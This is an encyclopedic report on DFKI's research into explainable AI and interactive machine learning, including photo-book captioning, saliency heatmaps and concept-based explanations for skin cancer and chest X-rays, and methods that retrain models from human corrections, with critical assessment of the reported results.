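# DFKI research on explainable AI and interactive machine learning

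## The research groups and the loop of explanation and correction

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. It is headquartered in Kaiserslautern, with further sites in Saarbrücken, Bremen, Oldenburg and Osnabrück, and laboratories in Berlin, Darmstadt and Lübeck. Public grants and industrial partners fund its work, which ranges from basic research to prototypes. Several of its 29 research departments study two problems with machine learning systems. The systems often give answers without an explanation, and people who notice a wrong answer usually have no way to correct the system.

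Most of DFKI's work combining explainable AI and interactive machine learning comes from the Interactive Machine Learning department, which Daniel Sonntag runs from Oldenburg and Saarbrücken. Andreas Dengel heads Smart Data and Knowledge Services in Kaiserslautern, and Kristian Kersting heads Foundations of Systems AI in Darmstadt.

Before DFKI was founded, Wolfgang Wahlster, who later led the centre, wrote his 1981 doctoral thesis in Hamburg on a component that explains the approximate inferences of a natural-language dialogue system. Sonntag joined Wahlster's department for intelligent user interfaces in 2004. By 2010, as he recalls in DFKI's *Daniel Sonntag interview*, the centre had a speech dialogue system for radiologists, and at the end of 2020 he brought his own research field to Oldenburg.

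### The basic terms

Explainable AI (XAI) methods show people why an AI system produced a given output. A typical example is a heatmap highlighting the part of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. In interactive machine learning (IML), people repeatedly inspect a model's output and give feedback that updates the model. Sonntag titled a 2019 talk on XAI and IML "two sides of the same coin".

The department's own web page, DFKI's *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses a looser definition that includes any algorithm or interface that supports machine learning through human interaction. The choice of definition determines whether some of the systems below count as interactive machine learning. For example, a tool that collects corrections but never retrains on them meets only the looser definition.

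In active learning, the model chooses which examples a person should label next, often those it is least sure about. Sonntag, Barz and Gouvêa (2024), in *A look under the hood of the Interactive Deep Learning Enterprise (No-IDLE)*, point out that the model's estimates are unreliable early in training, so this rule selects the wrong examples. Choosing examples by how well they represent the data avoids that problem but can waste a person's time on cases the model already handles with confidence. Newer methods combine the two. A virtual reality demonstration that DFKI (2026) showed in March gives the person more of the choice. The person moves among the data points, sees where the model is uncertain and which classes lack examples, and decides what to label.

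In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person corrects the model's explanation as well as its answer. Sonntag and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Teso and Kersting for the idea. XIL is usually aimed at models that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### The loop, step by step

No-IDLE was the department's three-year project on interactive deep learning, which lets users correct large neural networks. The 2024 report explains the loop with the example of an invented family, the Smiths, who describe a holiday in Canada aloud while software picks photos for a photo book and writes the captions.

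The model first gives an answer. One photo shows Sarah in front of Aunt Mary's car, and the caption states that this is Aunt Mary after taking the family to the airport.

Next, the system should show its reasons. In this scene, the Smiths see a name and a caption but no explanation of where either came from. If the software had marked the part of the picture that led it to "Mary", and that part was the car, Mr. Smith would know that the model had learned to recognise the car, and that it would probably confuse Mary with anyone who stood beside the car.

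Mr. Smith then corrects the system by saying "This is Sarah, not Mary". When several faces are on the screen, the system uses an eye tracker to work out which one he means. Speakers tend to look at a thing less than a second before they name it, so the system picks the face he is looking at. He could also rewrite the caption by hand, and the software would use the edit as feedback. Both methods correct only the answer. If he also told the system to ignore the car, the exchange would count as explanatory interactive learning.

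In the last step, the system corrects the face label and the caption on the page, and retrains the underlying models so that they learn to tell the two women apart. Sonntag and colleagues wanted a single correction to affect more than one task or image. Their models for different tasks would share an encoder, the part of a network that turns pictures and words into numbers, so that feedback on one task would also affect the others. A spoken name could be applied to a whole cluster of similar images. After the user names a face, the software could also show another and ask whether this is Mary again, which adds active learning to the same loop.

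### Two ways for a person to give a reason

According to Sonntag and colleagues, people can explain a correction in two ways. They can highlight the part of the input that matters for the answer, such as a few words in a sentence or a region of an image, or they can explain in free text why the answer is right. For example, Mr. Smith could circle Sarah's face, or he could say that Mary is the taller of the two.

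A training procedure can compare a highlight with the region the model relied on and penalise any mismatch. A written explanation has no location to compare, so the model can instead receive it as an additional input or learn to write such explanations alongside its answers, or a program can use it to generate further training examples. Sonntag and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained with explanations needed less data than models trained on labels alone, or performed better on new cases.

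They also concede that most of these methods had only been tested offline, where the model gets all the explanations at once. Learning is harder when a family fixes one caption on Monday and another on Thursday. Human explanations are also incomplete. The circle round Sarah's face leaves out nearly everything Mr. Smith knows about how she looks, and a model that treated it as complete would learn something false about which details matter.

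### Forgetting

Repeated small updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's performance on older tasks collapses as it trains on new data. The same adjustable weights hold both old and new knowledge, so a model that has just learned Sarah's face may get worse at captioning mountains.

Sonntag's group worked on this with image captions. Because human feedback is expensive, *Interactive Machine Learning for Image Captioning* (Hartmann, Anagnostopoulou and Sonntag, 2022) proposes multiplying it through data augmentation, the automatic variation of examples. *Putting Humans in the Image Captioning Loop* (Anagnostopoulou, Hartmann and Sonntag, 2023) describes the method. Replacing words with synonyms turns one corrected caption into three new ones, translation into Arabic or Spanish and back adds two, and a paraphrasing model adds five. Other software rotates, blurs or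 flips the picture. To reduce forgetting, the system uses memory replay, which stores some past examples and occasionally mixes them back in during training on new ones.

The same three researchers then tried both ideas in *Towards Adaptable and Interactive Image Captioning with Data Augmentation and Episodic Memory* (2023). Instead of collecting feedback from users, they used existing captions from VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people. They gave the model the data in successive portions to simulate new subjects arriving over time. Memory replay helped the model keep what it had learned from earlier portions. Augmentation, which the original plan relied on to stretch scarce feedback, made the results worse.

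### What No-IDLE planned and what it tested

Much of the 2024 report describes work the group intended to do, including the personalised captions, the learning from explanations and the user experiments, although the scene with Sarah draws on an existing demonstration with three wall-sized screens. The experiments would typically have 20 to 80 participants each and would test whether the system learns to recognise new people, how long that takes, and whether lay users can cope with it.

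The project ended on 31 March 2026. DFKI lists a photo book demonstrator and 50 peer-reviewed publications among the results, 22 of them full papers. At least three of the publications are about the photo book.

*Personalised and Contextualised Image Captioning* (Anagnostopoulou, Bittner and colleagues, 2025) introduces CUTIE, a captioning tool tested with seven people. CUTIE is fairly close to the Sarah scene, but without the eye tracker. An object detector draws boxes around the people in a photo, and the user clicks on a box and types a name. One model writes a plain caption, then a large language model rewrites it with the names, place and date. The user can ask for changes, and the request goes back to the language model along with the first version.

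A correction alters the next caption only because the language model reads it as part of its input, and no weights change. CUTIE stores the feedback, which Anagnostopoulou and colleagues say can be used to fine-tune the components in the future. The press release on the finished project, DFKI's *No-IDLE*, credits the corrections with "allowing the system to gradually adapt to individual preferences", but the 2025 paper does not support that. Judging by that paper, CUTIE is interactive machine learning in the department's loose sense but not yet in the strict one.

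The seven participants also used ChatGPT for the same task and preferred it. They rated CUTIE 64 out of 100 for usability and ChatGPT 81. Their average ratings for caption quality were 3.29 out of 5 for CUTIE and 4.00 for ChatGPT. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues call ChatGPT's scores "slightly higher", which understates the 17-point gap in usability, though seven people are too few to settle much. The participants' comments are more useful than the averages. One participant liked CUTIE's quick, prewritten captions, but also liked that ChatGPT asked questions back, which is what No-IDLE had wanted its own system to do.

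In *Eliciting Multimodal Approaches for Machine Learning-assisted Photobook Creation*, Bittner, Barz and Sonntag (2025) explored whether people would correct a photo book by means such as looking and talking. They asked 14 people who had made photo books before to propose ways to carry out 14 tasks without mouse and keyboard. The researchers showed them a mock-up that did not react and told them to assume that it would understand anything they did. For adding a person's name to a caption, nine proposals used speech alone and four combined speech with touch. The results were similar for fixing a false statement in a caption.

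Gaze did not reach the threshold of three proposals for any task in this first round. In the second round, after the researchers had presented a list of input methods with videos, it reached the threshold only for inserting a picture and calling up alternative captions. Ten of the 14 participants had never used eye tracking, which probably explains much of this. But touching a face while saying a name identifies the face just as well as looking at it, and needs no special hardware.

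The third publication, *Interactive Multimodal Photobook Co-Creation in Virtual Reality* (Bittner, Leist and colleagues, 2025), presents a virtual reality version that takes speech, gaze and controller input, supports step-by-step learning from user behaviour, and is intended as a testbed for later studies. The CUTIE trial and the mock-up study both fell short of the planned 20 participants, and neither measured whether a model recognised anyone better after a correction. For the photo book, the group has tested how people like to give feedback but has mostly not tested the last step of the loop, whether corrections improve the model. Evidence on that step has to come from the group's retraining experiments in other fields.

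### Two purposes of an explanation

One of No-IDLE's goals was to let users understand why a system made a prediction and adjust its reasoning if the prediction was wrong. These purposes are better considered separately, because an explanation can help with either one without helping with the other.

Explanations serve two purposes. The first is to help a person judge an output. An explanation does this well if people who see it accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones, even if the model does not change. The second is to give the person something to correct. An explanation does this well if the model improves after the update and the correction takes no more effort than someone would be willing to put in.

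A mark on Mary's car would help Mr. Smith judge the caption at once, but he can't use it to correct the software unless the software accepts feedback such as "ignore the car". The difference between judging a caption and correcting the software is clearest when the answer is right and the reason is wrong. If the photo does show Mary but the mark is still on the car, someone who only wants to finish the book can accept the label. For training, this is among the most valuable cases to catch, because the label alone would never reveal the fault.

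Much of what researchers measure about explanations relates directly to neither purpose. Sonntag and colleagues planned to score generated explanations by how closely they match explanations that people wrote for the same questions. A model could score well and still give reasons unrelated to how it reached its answer. They also hoped that richer interaction would increase trust in the model's decisions, but more trust is good only when the decisions are right. A plausible reason for a wrong diagnosis also raises trust, and leaves the doctor worse off than if the model had given no reason.

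## How the systems explain their outputs

The way the software produces an explanation affects how closely it matches the actual reasons for the model's output. DFKI's groups have studied this mostly on skin cancer, where dermatologists have names for the features they look for and can compare them with what the software shows.

### Heatmaps in the Skincare project

*The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (Sonntag, Nunnari and Profitlich, 2020) describes an EU-funded project in which DFKI built decision support for skin lesions. A user uploads a photo taken through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier for skin, and the system ranks up to eight possible diagnoses. It can also overlay the photo with a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts that contributed most to the output, computed with either Grad-CAM or RISE.

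Grad-CAM looks inside the network. A convolutional network passes a photo through a series of layers, and each layer holds a set of small grids called activation maps. A grid has high values where the layer has detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM takes one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would change if each value in a grid changed slightly. The average of these gradients over the grid is the weight of that activation map:

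$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y$ is the score for the diagnosis, $A^k$ is the activation map with number $k$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer had only two activation maps, one for dark dots with a weight of 0.5 and one for hairs with a weight of −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 would get 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and light up. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 would get −0.6, which becomes zero.

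RISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers the photo with a random pattern of black squares, records the score, and repeats this with new patterns. A pixel's saliency is roughly the average score over the runs where it stayed visible. If the melanoma score stays high whenever the centre of the lesion is visible, the centre gets a high saliency.

Grad-CAM is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but its map is no finer than the grid of the network layer it uses. RISE can produce much finer maps, but Sonntag and colleagues reported that it needs more than 1,000 predictions per photo, plus memory to accumulate the results. A year later, the same group put the number of predictions in the hundreds of thousands and found in first trials that RISE identified the relevant regions less reliably on skin than on everyday objects.

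### Do heatmaps match what dermatologists look for?

In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021) tested how far Grad-CAM maps coincide with the features dermatologists use. The test images came from a 2018 competition of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public image archive. Experts had checked 2,386 photos of melanomas and moles for five features (globules, streaks, pigment network, negative network and milia-like cysts) and marked at least one in 1,963 of them.

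The researchers trained two networks on about 20,000 other ISIC photos. VGG16 is the older design and gave maps of 24 × 24 cells. ResNet50 classified slightly better but gave maps of only 8 × 8 cells. They turned each map into a black-and-white mask by keeping the cells above a threshold, and compared the mask with the experts' markings using the Jaccard index, the overlap of two regions divided by their union:

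$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the map marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 50, and they share 20, then J is 20/130, or about 0.15. Most of the averages in the study were lower.

| Feature | VGG16, mean J | ResNet50, mean J |
|---|---|---|
| Globules | 0.067 | 0.079 |
| Milia-like cysts | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Negative network | 0.044 | 0.100 |
| Pigment network | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| Streaks | 0.062 | 0.041 |
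| All five combined | 0.132 | 0.136 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the threshold for each row to give the best average on these same photos. The best specialised network in the 2018 competition, trained directly on expert markings, reached 0.307. Nunnari and colleagues conclude that heatmaps could substitute for such a network when there is no money for expert markings. Contrary to their expectations, the finer maps of VGG16 brought no overall advantage.

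They then split the photos by true diagnosis and by whether the network had classified them correctly. With VGG16, the average overlap was 0.135 for the 279 melanomas it recognised and 0.086 for the 158 it missed, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that if the software reports a melanoma but highlights skin that no dermatologist would mark, the doctor has a reason to doubt the result.

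The results don't support that example. The group with low overlap consists of melanomas that the network misclassified. A false alarm over a mole is a misclassified mole, and overlap was slightly higher for misclassified moles (0.143) than for correctly classified ones (0.134). An odd-looking map might still help a doctor catch a missed melanoma, which is the more dangerous mistake. But overlap within each group varies by about 0.1, twice the gap between the two melanoma groups, so one map is weak evidence. ResNet50 showed no significant difference.

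Overlap may be low because the network relied on something other than the five features, or because the map is too coarse to show what it relied on. One cell of an 8 × 8 map covers a sixty-fourth of the photo. If a streak fills a tenth of one cell, J can't exceed 0.1 even when the map picks out exactly the right cell. Coarse maps also limit attempts to retrain a network on corrected heatmaps, as *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) acknowledges.

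High overlap wouldn't show that the network reasons like an expert either. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that many saliency methods give much the same map whatever the network has learned, because they mostly trace edges. This is especially misleading for skin lesions, since features at the border often do indicate melanoma. A map that outlines the border would look like expert reasoning even if it came from a network with random weights.

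Even a map that correctly shows which region of an image influenced the network's output does not show which feature in that region mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If the map highlights the lower left of a lesion and a dermatologist finds a suspicious structure there, the dermatologist will assume that the network used it. But the network may have used a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

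### Concepts as directions

Dengel's department in Kaiserslautern tried to close this gap by explaining the system's answer in terms dermatologists use. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) argue that heatmaps suit objects such as cars, whose tyres and headlights sit in separate places, whereas the features of a skin lesion overlap and spread across the whole image.

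Their method uses concept activation vectors, which other researchers had introduced for everyday images. It starts with photos that experts have labelled as showing or not showing a concept, such as irregular streaks. The software runs each photo through the trained network and records the activations in one layer as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the points with streaks from the points without. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the side with streaks.

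The next step is to find out whether the diagnosis depends on that direction:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations that photo $x$ produces in the chosen layer, $h$ for the rest of the network from there to the score for a diagnosis, and $v_C$ for the concept vector. If $S_C$ is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "streaks" would raise the diagnosis score. The concept's TCAV score is the share of a diagnosis's photos for which $S_C$ is positive. A TCAV score of 0.8 for irregular streaks and melanoma would mean that this change raises the melanoma score in 80 of 100 melanoma photos. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the increase.

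Lucieri and colleagues applied this to a network from the University of Campinas in Brazil that had done well in a 2017 competition. They took the concept labels from two public collections, using 823 photos from derm7pt and 200 from PH². Irregular streaks, atypical pigment network and blue-whitish veils shifted the network's prediction towards melanoma, while regular streaks and typical pigment network shifted it towards a harmless mole, which agrees with the textbooks. On PH², many of the concept classifiers did little better than chance, which the researchers attributed to the small number of examples.

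This is better evidence than a heatmap because it connects a named feature with the network's internal calculations. But irregular streaks are a sign of melanoma, so the photos with streaks will include more melanomas than the photos without. The streak vector may therefore point partly towards melanoma in general, in which case it would raise the melanoma score whether or not the network responds to streaks. The researchers did compare their vectors with 50 vectors trained on random labels, but they left melanomas and moles out of the photos for those. The comparison rules out noise, but it doesn't show whether a vector represents the concept or the diagnosis. Training the streak vector on melanomas alone would have been a harder test.

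### From vectors to sentences

*ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2022) describes three components that turn concept vectors into explanations a doctor can read. The first uses the concept classifiers to estimate which concepts are present in a new photo. The second locates each concept by covering each part of the photo in turn with a soft, blurred patch and recording where the concept's score changes most. The third uses rules to write a sentence. It grades the evidence for each concept as absent, moderate or strong, and uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether the concept counted for or against the diagnosis. In the sentence, concepts that counted against the diagnosis come after the word "despite".

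In one published example, the network classified a lesion as a mole when the recorded diagnosis was melanoma. ExAID's text listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that classification. A dermatologist who read the list would probably look again, so the explanation could help even though the classification was wrong. In another example, the network classified a blue mole as a melanoma, and the text listed a blue-whitish veil that wasn't there.

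The text's accuracy depends on the concept classifiers. On photos from the same two collections, their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections, ranged from 59% for regression structures to 79% for pigment network. The scores fell to 52% and 50% on two features in a different ISIC collection. Lucieri and colleagues describe this as a failure and blame differing annotation standards and poor image quality. They show where the system locates concepts only through sample pictures, and they set the cut-off for each picture by hand, based on the size of the region experts had marked.

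The researchers call the work a proof of principle, and their evaluation did not include any dermatologist's decisions. DFKI presents ExAID as a showcase on its project page, alongside a 2021 paper on the ethics of the skin classifier.

SkinDoc, a more recent smartphone app from the same department, presents this research to the public. According to DFKI's press release *SkinDoc* (2025), the app checks that the photo is usable, gives a preliminary diagnosis, and then shows a heatmap, an analysis of the lesion's symmetry, and an outline separating the lesion from healthy skin. DFKI has worked on the prototype since 2020 and put it on permanent display at the German Museum of Technology in Berlin in January 2025. The release mentions neither concept vectors nor any accuracy figure. It says the heatmap shows "which areas were crucial for the diagnosis", a stronger claim than the research on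 heatmaps supports.

### Sensor readings

The Kaiserslautern researchers have also tried written explanations for sensor data. Lucieri and colleagues list TSXplain, a 2019 method by Munir, Siddiqui and others in the group, among the systems that fill a text template with auxiliary information. TSXplain uses statistical features of the signal.

If a network monitors a pump's pressure sensor and raises an alarm, an explanation of this type could be that the pressure peaked well above its average shortly before the alarm. An engineer can check that against the readings in seconds, which is an advantage over a heatmap. But the peak can be real without being the reason for the alarm, since the network may have responded to a slow drift that began an hour earlier. To find out, the engineer could replace the peak with ordinary values and run the network again. If the network still raises the alarm,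 the peak was not the reason for it.

### Chest X-rays and the concept bottleneck

ExAID explains an already trained network, while a concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in. The bottleneck model first scores the image for each of a list of named concepts, then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone.

Sonntag's department used this design in *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024), which it presented at a conference in April 2025. A model trained on biomedical images and text scores each chest X-ray for concepts such as lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and consolidation. The scores determine the classification and also go to a group of language-model agents, which look up relevant medical information and write a radiology report. *CBM-RAG* (Alam,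 Srivastav and colleagues, 2025), a demonstration version, shows the user the concepts, with heatmaps and each concept's contribution to the result.

In a simple concept bottleneck model, each concept's contribution to a diagnosis is its score multiplied by its weight. If lung opacity scores 0.8 and has a weight of 1.5 for pneumonia, it adds 1.2 to the pneumonia score. The model's last step uses exactly this number, so it explains that step more faithfully than a heatmap could. However, the concept scores may not measure what their names suggest. The "pleural effusion" score, for example, may respond to the drainage tube that patients with fluid around the lungs often have, rather than to the fluid itself.

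*AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on building smaller bottlenecks, treats unwarranted trust in plausible explanations as a risk for all work on concept bottlenecks. The written report adds another risk. The concept scores only guide the agents, so a language model can add a sentence that no score supports.

The model classified 81% of images correctly on COVID-QU, a public collection of chest X-rays. The reports scored between 84% and 90% on five measures. According to DFKI's *IML at MICCAI 2026* (2026), five language models rated them for semantic similarity, accuracy, correctness, clinical usefulness and consistency.

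Language models are cheap to run as judges and can score thousands of reports. They can detect when a report contradicts itself or departs from a reference text, but they can't establish that the patient has fluid around the lung or that the classifier relied on the concept the report mentions. Their rating of "clinical usefulness" is a prediction of what a radiologist would think, and five models trained on much the same text may all make the same mistake. The scores are a reason to have radiologists assess the reports, which would be the actual test.

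At a workshop in 2026, the department presented LocSAM3, which learns from rough boxes and concept names and then outlines a named finding on a chest X-ray pixel by pixel. A radiologist can at least check whether the area labeled "effusion" is where the effusion is. According to another group's *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG* (2026), adding visual concepts can make generated X-ray reports more accurate, contrary to the common assumption that transparency reduces performance.

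### What explanations did for dermatologists

The best evidence on how doctors react to such explanations comes from outside DFKI, in a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues led by the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in Heidelberg. Fourteen dermatologists marked and labelled features on 3,611 photos, and the researchers trained a network to recognise those features. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so the features it names are the ones that determined the diagnosis, as in a concept bottleneck.

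The researchers also tested directly whether the network used the regions that Grad-CAM had marked as important. They scrambled the pixels in those regions and measured how much the network's output changed. However, the output can also change just because scrambled skin looks unlike anything in the training photos.

In the main experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed photos of melanomas and moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation.

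| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis helped clinicians, but adding an explanation improved their results by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised their confidence by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%. Clinicians also accepted more of the system's mistakes when it explained them, though that increase wasn't statistically significant either.

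Clinicians' trust may come partly from familiarity. When they and the system both diagnosed melanoma, their trust increased with the overlap between their reasons and the system's. In the preprint, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) accept that training a system to give human-like reasons may stop it from finding patterns that humans miss.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tested 76 dermatologists on 16 photos each. Accuracy was 79.9% with the diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations, and this time the difference was significant. The researchers suggest that showing only the explanation the system was most confident about helped; the earlier version had shown all of them. The dermatologists saw the same photos twice, always with the explanations second, so some of the gain could come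 from the second look.

The new system was also more accurate than the old one because it could learn from photos without expert labels. To allow this, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features. The two outputs share most of the network, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the features shown on the screen. The new system's explanations helped dermatologists more, but they are less certain to be the actual reasons for its diagnoses.

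## How people's corrections change a model, and how doctors responded

If a dermatologist sees that a network diagnosed a melanoma based on a ruler at the edge of the photo, software can use that observation to change the network in two ways. It can add training examples in which the ruler doesn't help predict the diagnosis, or penalise the network during training for relying on the ruler.

### Corrections as new training images

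*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, the original form of explanatory interactive learning, which corrects a model by adding training examples. Teso and Kersting presented the method at a conference in 2019. It did not come from DFKI. Teso worked at KU Leuven and Kersting at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Kersting says his DFKI post began in 2022.

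CAIPI begins like ordinary active learning. The software picks an example and predicts its label. It then explains the prediction with LIME, a tool that makes many altered copies of the example, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The words or image patches with the largest weights in that formula form the explanation.

The person checks the label and the explanation, and corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, they mark that part. CAIPI then makes several copies of the example with the same label and fills the marked part of each with random values. If a model recognised coats by a grey square in the corner, the new images show the same coat with squares of other shades. After the model is retrained on these images, the square no longer helps it recognise coats.

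For a simple linear classifier, Teso and Kersting show why this works. Let the score be $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, where only the feature $\phi_1$ is relevant. Two copies that differ only in $\phi_2$, and that both lie exactly on the classifier's margin, must have the same score:

$$w_2\,(\phi_2' - \phi_2'') = 0$$

The two values of $\phi_2$ differ, so the weight $w_2$ has to be zero. The copies don't guarantee that a neural network will ignore $\phi_2$, but they tend to make it rely on $\phi_2$ less.

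The researchers tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothes. They put a square in one corner of each picture. Its shade indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and more counterexamples raised it above the 85% reached by an earlier method that penalises wrong reasons directly. Software simulated the corrections, with a complete and correct one for every training picture.

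A second test used images that two rules classified equally well, so labels alone could not show which rule was meant. Corrections steered one classifier, which tends to use few features, towards the chosen rule, but had little effect on a similar classifier that spreads its weight over many features. Even a perfect correction can therefore change little if the model is the wrong type.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch a system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images in three sessions. The system made the same predictions in each session. Without explanations, 6 students believed that it had learned the correct rule. When the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, 11 believed it, and when they kept highlighting the wrong ones, only 2 did. The explanations helped the students judge the system, but the students did not correct it.

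### Penalising a shortcut in a metal press

By 2024 Kersting was also listing DFKI as an affiliation, and his group was penalising wrong reasons during training. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, worked with time series such as sensor readings. A person marks the stretches of a curve that should not matter, and the training procedure minimises this loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\big(a_t(x)\,e_t(x)\big)^2$$

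The term $L_{\text{answer}}$ measures how wrong the answers are. The value $e_t(x)$ is the contribution of the reading at time $t$ to the output for recording $x$, and $a_t(x)$ is 1 where the person marked the curve and 0 elsewhere. $D$ is the number of recordings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before averaging, a marked reading with a contribution of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, and an unmarked reading adds nothing.

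The main test used recordings from a real high-speed press for metal parts, in which the network had to detect defective runs. The speed of the press changes the force curves without affecting quality, but in the training data the network could use it as a shortcut. An expert marked the regions that vary with speed, and feedback on part of this area raised average test accuracy from 0.66 to 0.78. New explanations then showed that the network was still relying on other irrelevant regions, and feedback on the full area raised accuracy to 0.82. A network trained on data without the shortcut reached 0.95, so the corrections recovered slightly more than half of the lost accuracy.

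Some shortcuts, such as a hum that runs through a whole recording, have no position in time, so the method also lets people mark frequencies. Kraus and colleagues added one shortcut in time and one in frequency to a collection of sleep recordings, and accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.10. Feedback on time alone raised it to 0.24, feedback on frequency alone lowered it to 0.04, and both together raised it to 0.48. A network that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another.

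In further tests with simulated feedback, marking only 5% of the examples helped considerably, and the method still worked when a tenth of the feedback contained random errors. But an expert's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because someone who wrongly believes that a region is irrelevant will mark it every time.

DFKI's Interactive Machine Learning department also worked on manufacturing in MASTER, an EU project that ran from January 2023 to June 2026. The project's page in CORDIS, the EU's research database, is titled *Mixed reality ecosystem for teaching robotics in manufacturing* and describes a virtual and augmented reality platform for training workers in robotics. Going by that description, workers use MASTER to learn robotics, not to correct a model.

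### Penalising wrong heatmaps of skin lesions

Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag applied a similar penalty to skin cancer in *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*. Their software turns the Grad-CAM heatmap into a black-and-white mask, which a dermatologist could correct by switching pixels on or off. The network then trains on the corrected diagnosis and the corrected mask together:

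$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{cls} + \lambda\,L_{exp}$$

$L_{cls}$ is the classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. $L_{exp}$ is the explanation loss, which compares the network's mask with the corrected one. The researchers define it as the Jaccard index, but training minimises the loss, so taken literally this would make the masks overlap less. They later call it a "Jaccard loss", which usually means one minus the index. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses, from 0, where only the diagnosis counts, to 1, where only the mask counts.

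This method needs only the new photos and their corrections. Unlike CAIPI, it doesn't need the original training data, which a clinic may not have.

The researchers simulated the feedback with the expert markings from the ISIC 2018 collection, so no dermatologist took part in the experiment. They combined the masks for all five skin features into one. They then fine-tuned a network on 80% of the photos and tested it on 10%. In the table, sensitivity is the share of lesions of each type that the network recognised.

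| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity, melanoma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Sensitivity, moles | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity, benign keratosis | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The researchers conclude that the combined loss improves explanations "while preserving classification accuracy". At λ = 0.3, the network maintained its average sensitivity, but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. It correctly identified slightly more melanomas but far fewer moles, which would mean more false alarms in a clinic.

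Accuracy was highest at λ = 1, but the network missed about half the melanomas. About three quarters of the photos in the collection show moles, so a network that favours moles gets a high accuracy even if it misses many melanomas. If the test photos had the same mix, they included only about 44 melanomas, and the number missed rose from about 11 to about 22.

A second experiment supports the claim better. The researchers supplied the feedback in 20 batches, which is closer to how corrections would arrive in practice. With the combined loss, accuracy went from 0.77 after the first batch to 0.76 after the last, while average sensitivity rose from 0.66 to 0.70 and the Jaccard index from 0.12 to 0.14. Classification stayed about as good, but the heatmaps improved only slightly, and the Jaccard index varied by about 0.1 between photos.

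Even a large improvement would not show whether the basis for the network's classifications had changed, because training rewarded the network for producing heatmaps that match the masks, so better matches would be expected either way. In the clothing and metal press experiments, the test data lacked the shortcut, so higher accuracy was independent evidence that the models relied on it less. The skin experiment had no such test. Researchers could build one by adding rulers to the melanoma photos in the training set and to random photos in the test set.

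### Asking doctors for fewer labels

*EdgeAL* (Kadir, Alam and Sonntag, 2023) applied active learning to optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows cross-sections of the retina. Specialists normally label whole scans to train a network that outlines retinal layers and pockets of fluid. With EdgeAL, they label only selected regions, which are meant to be those where the network is uncertain.

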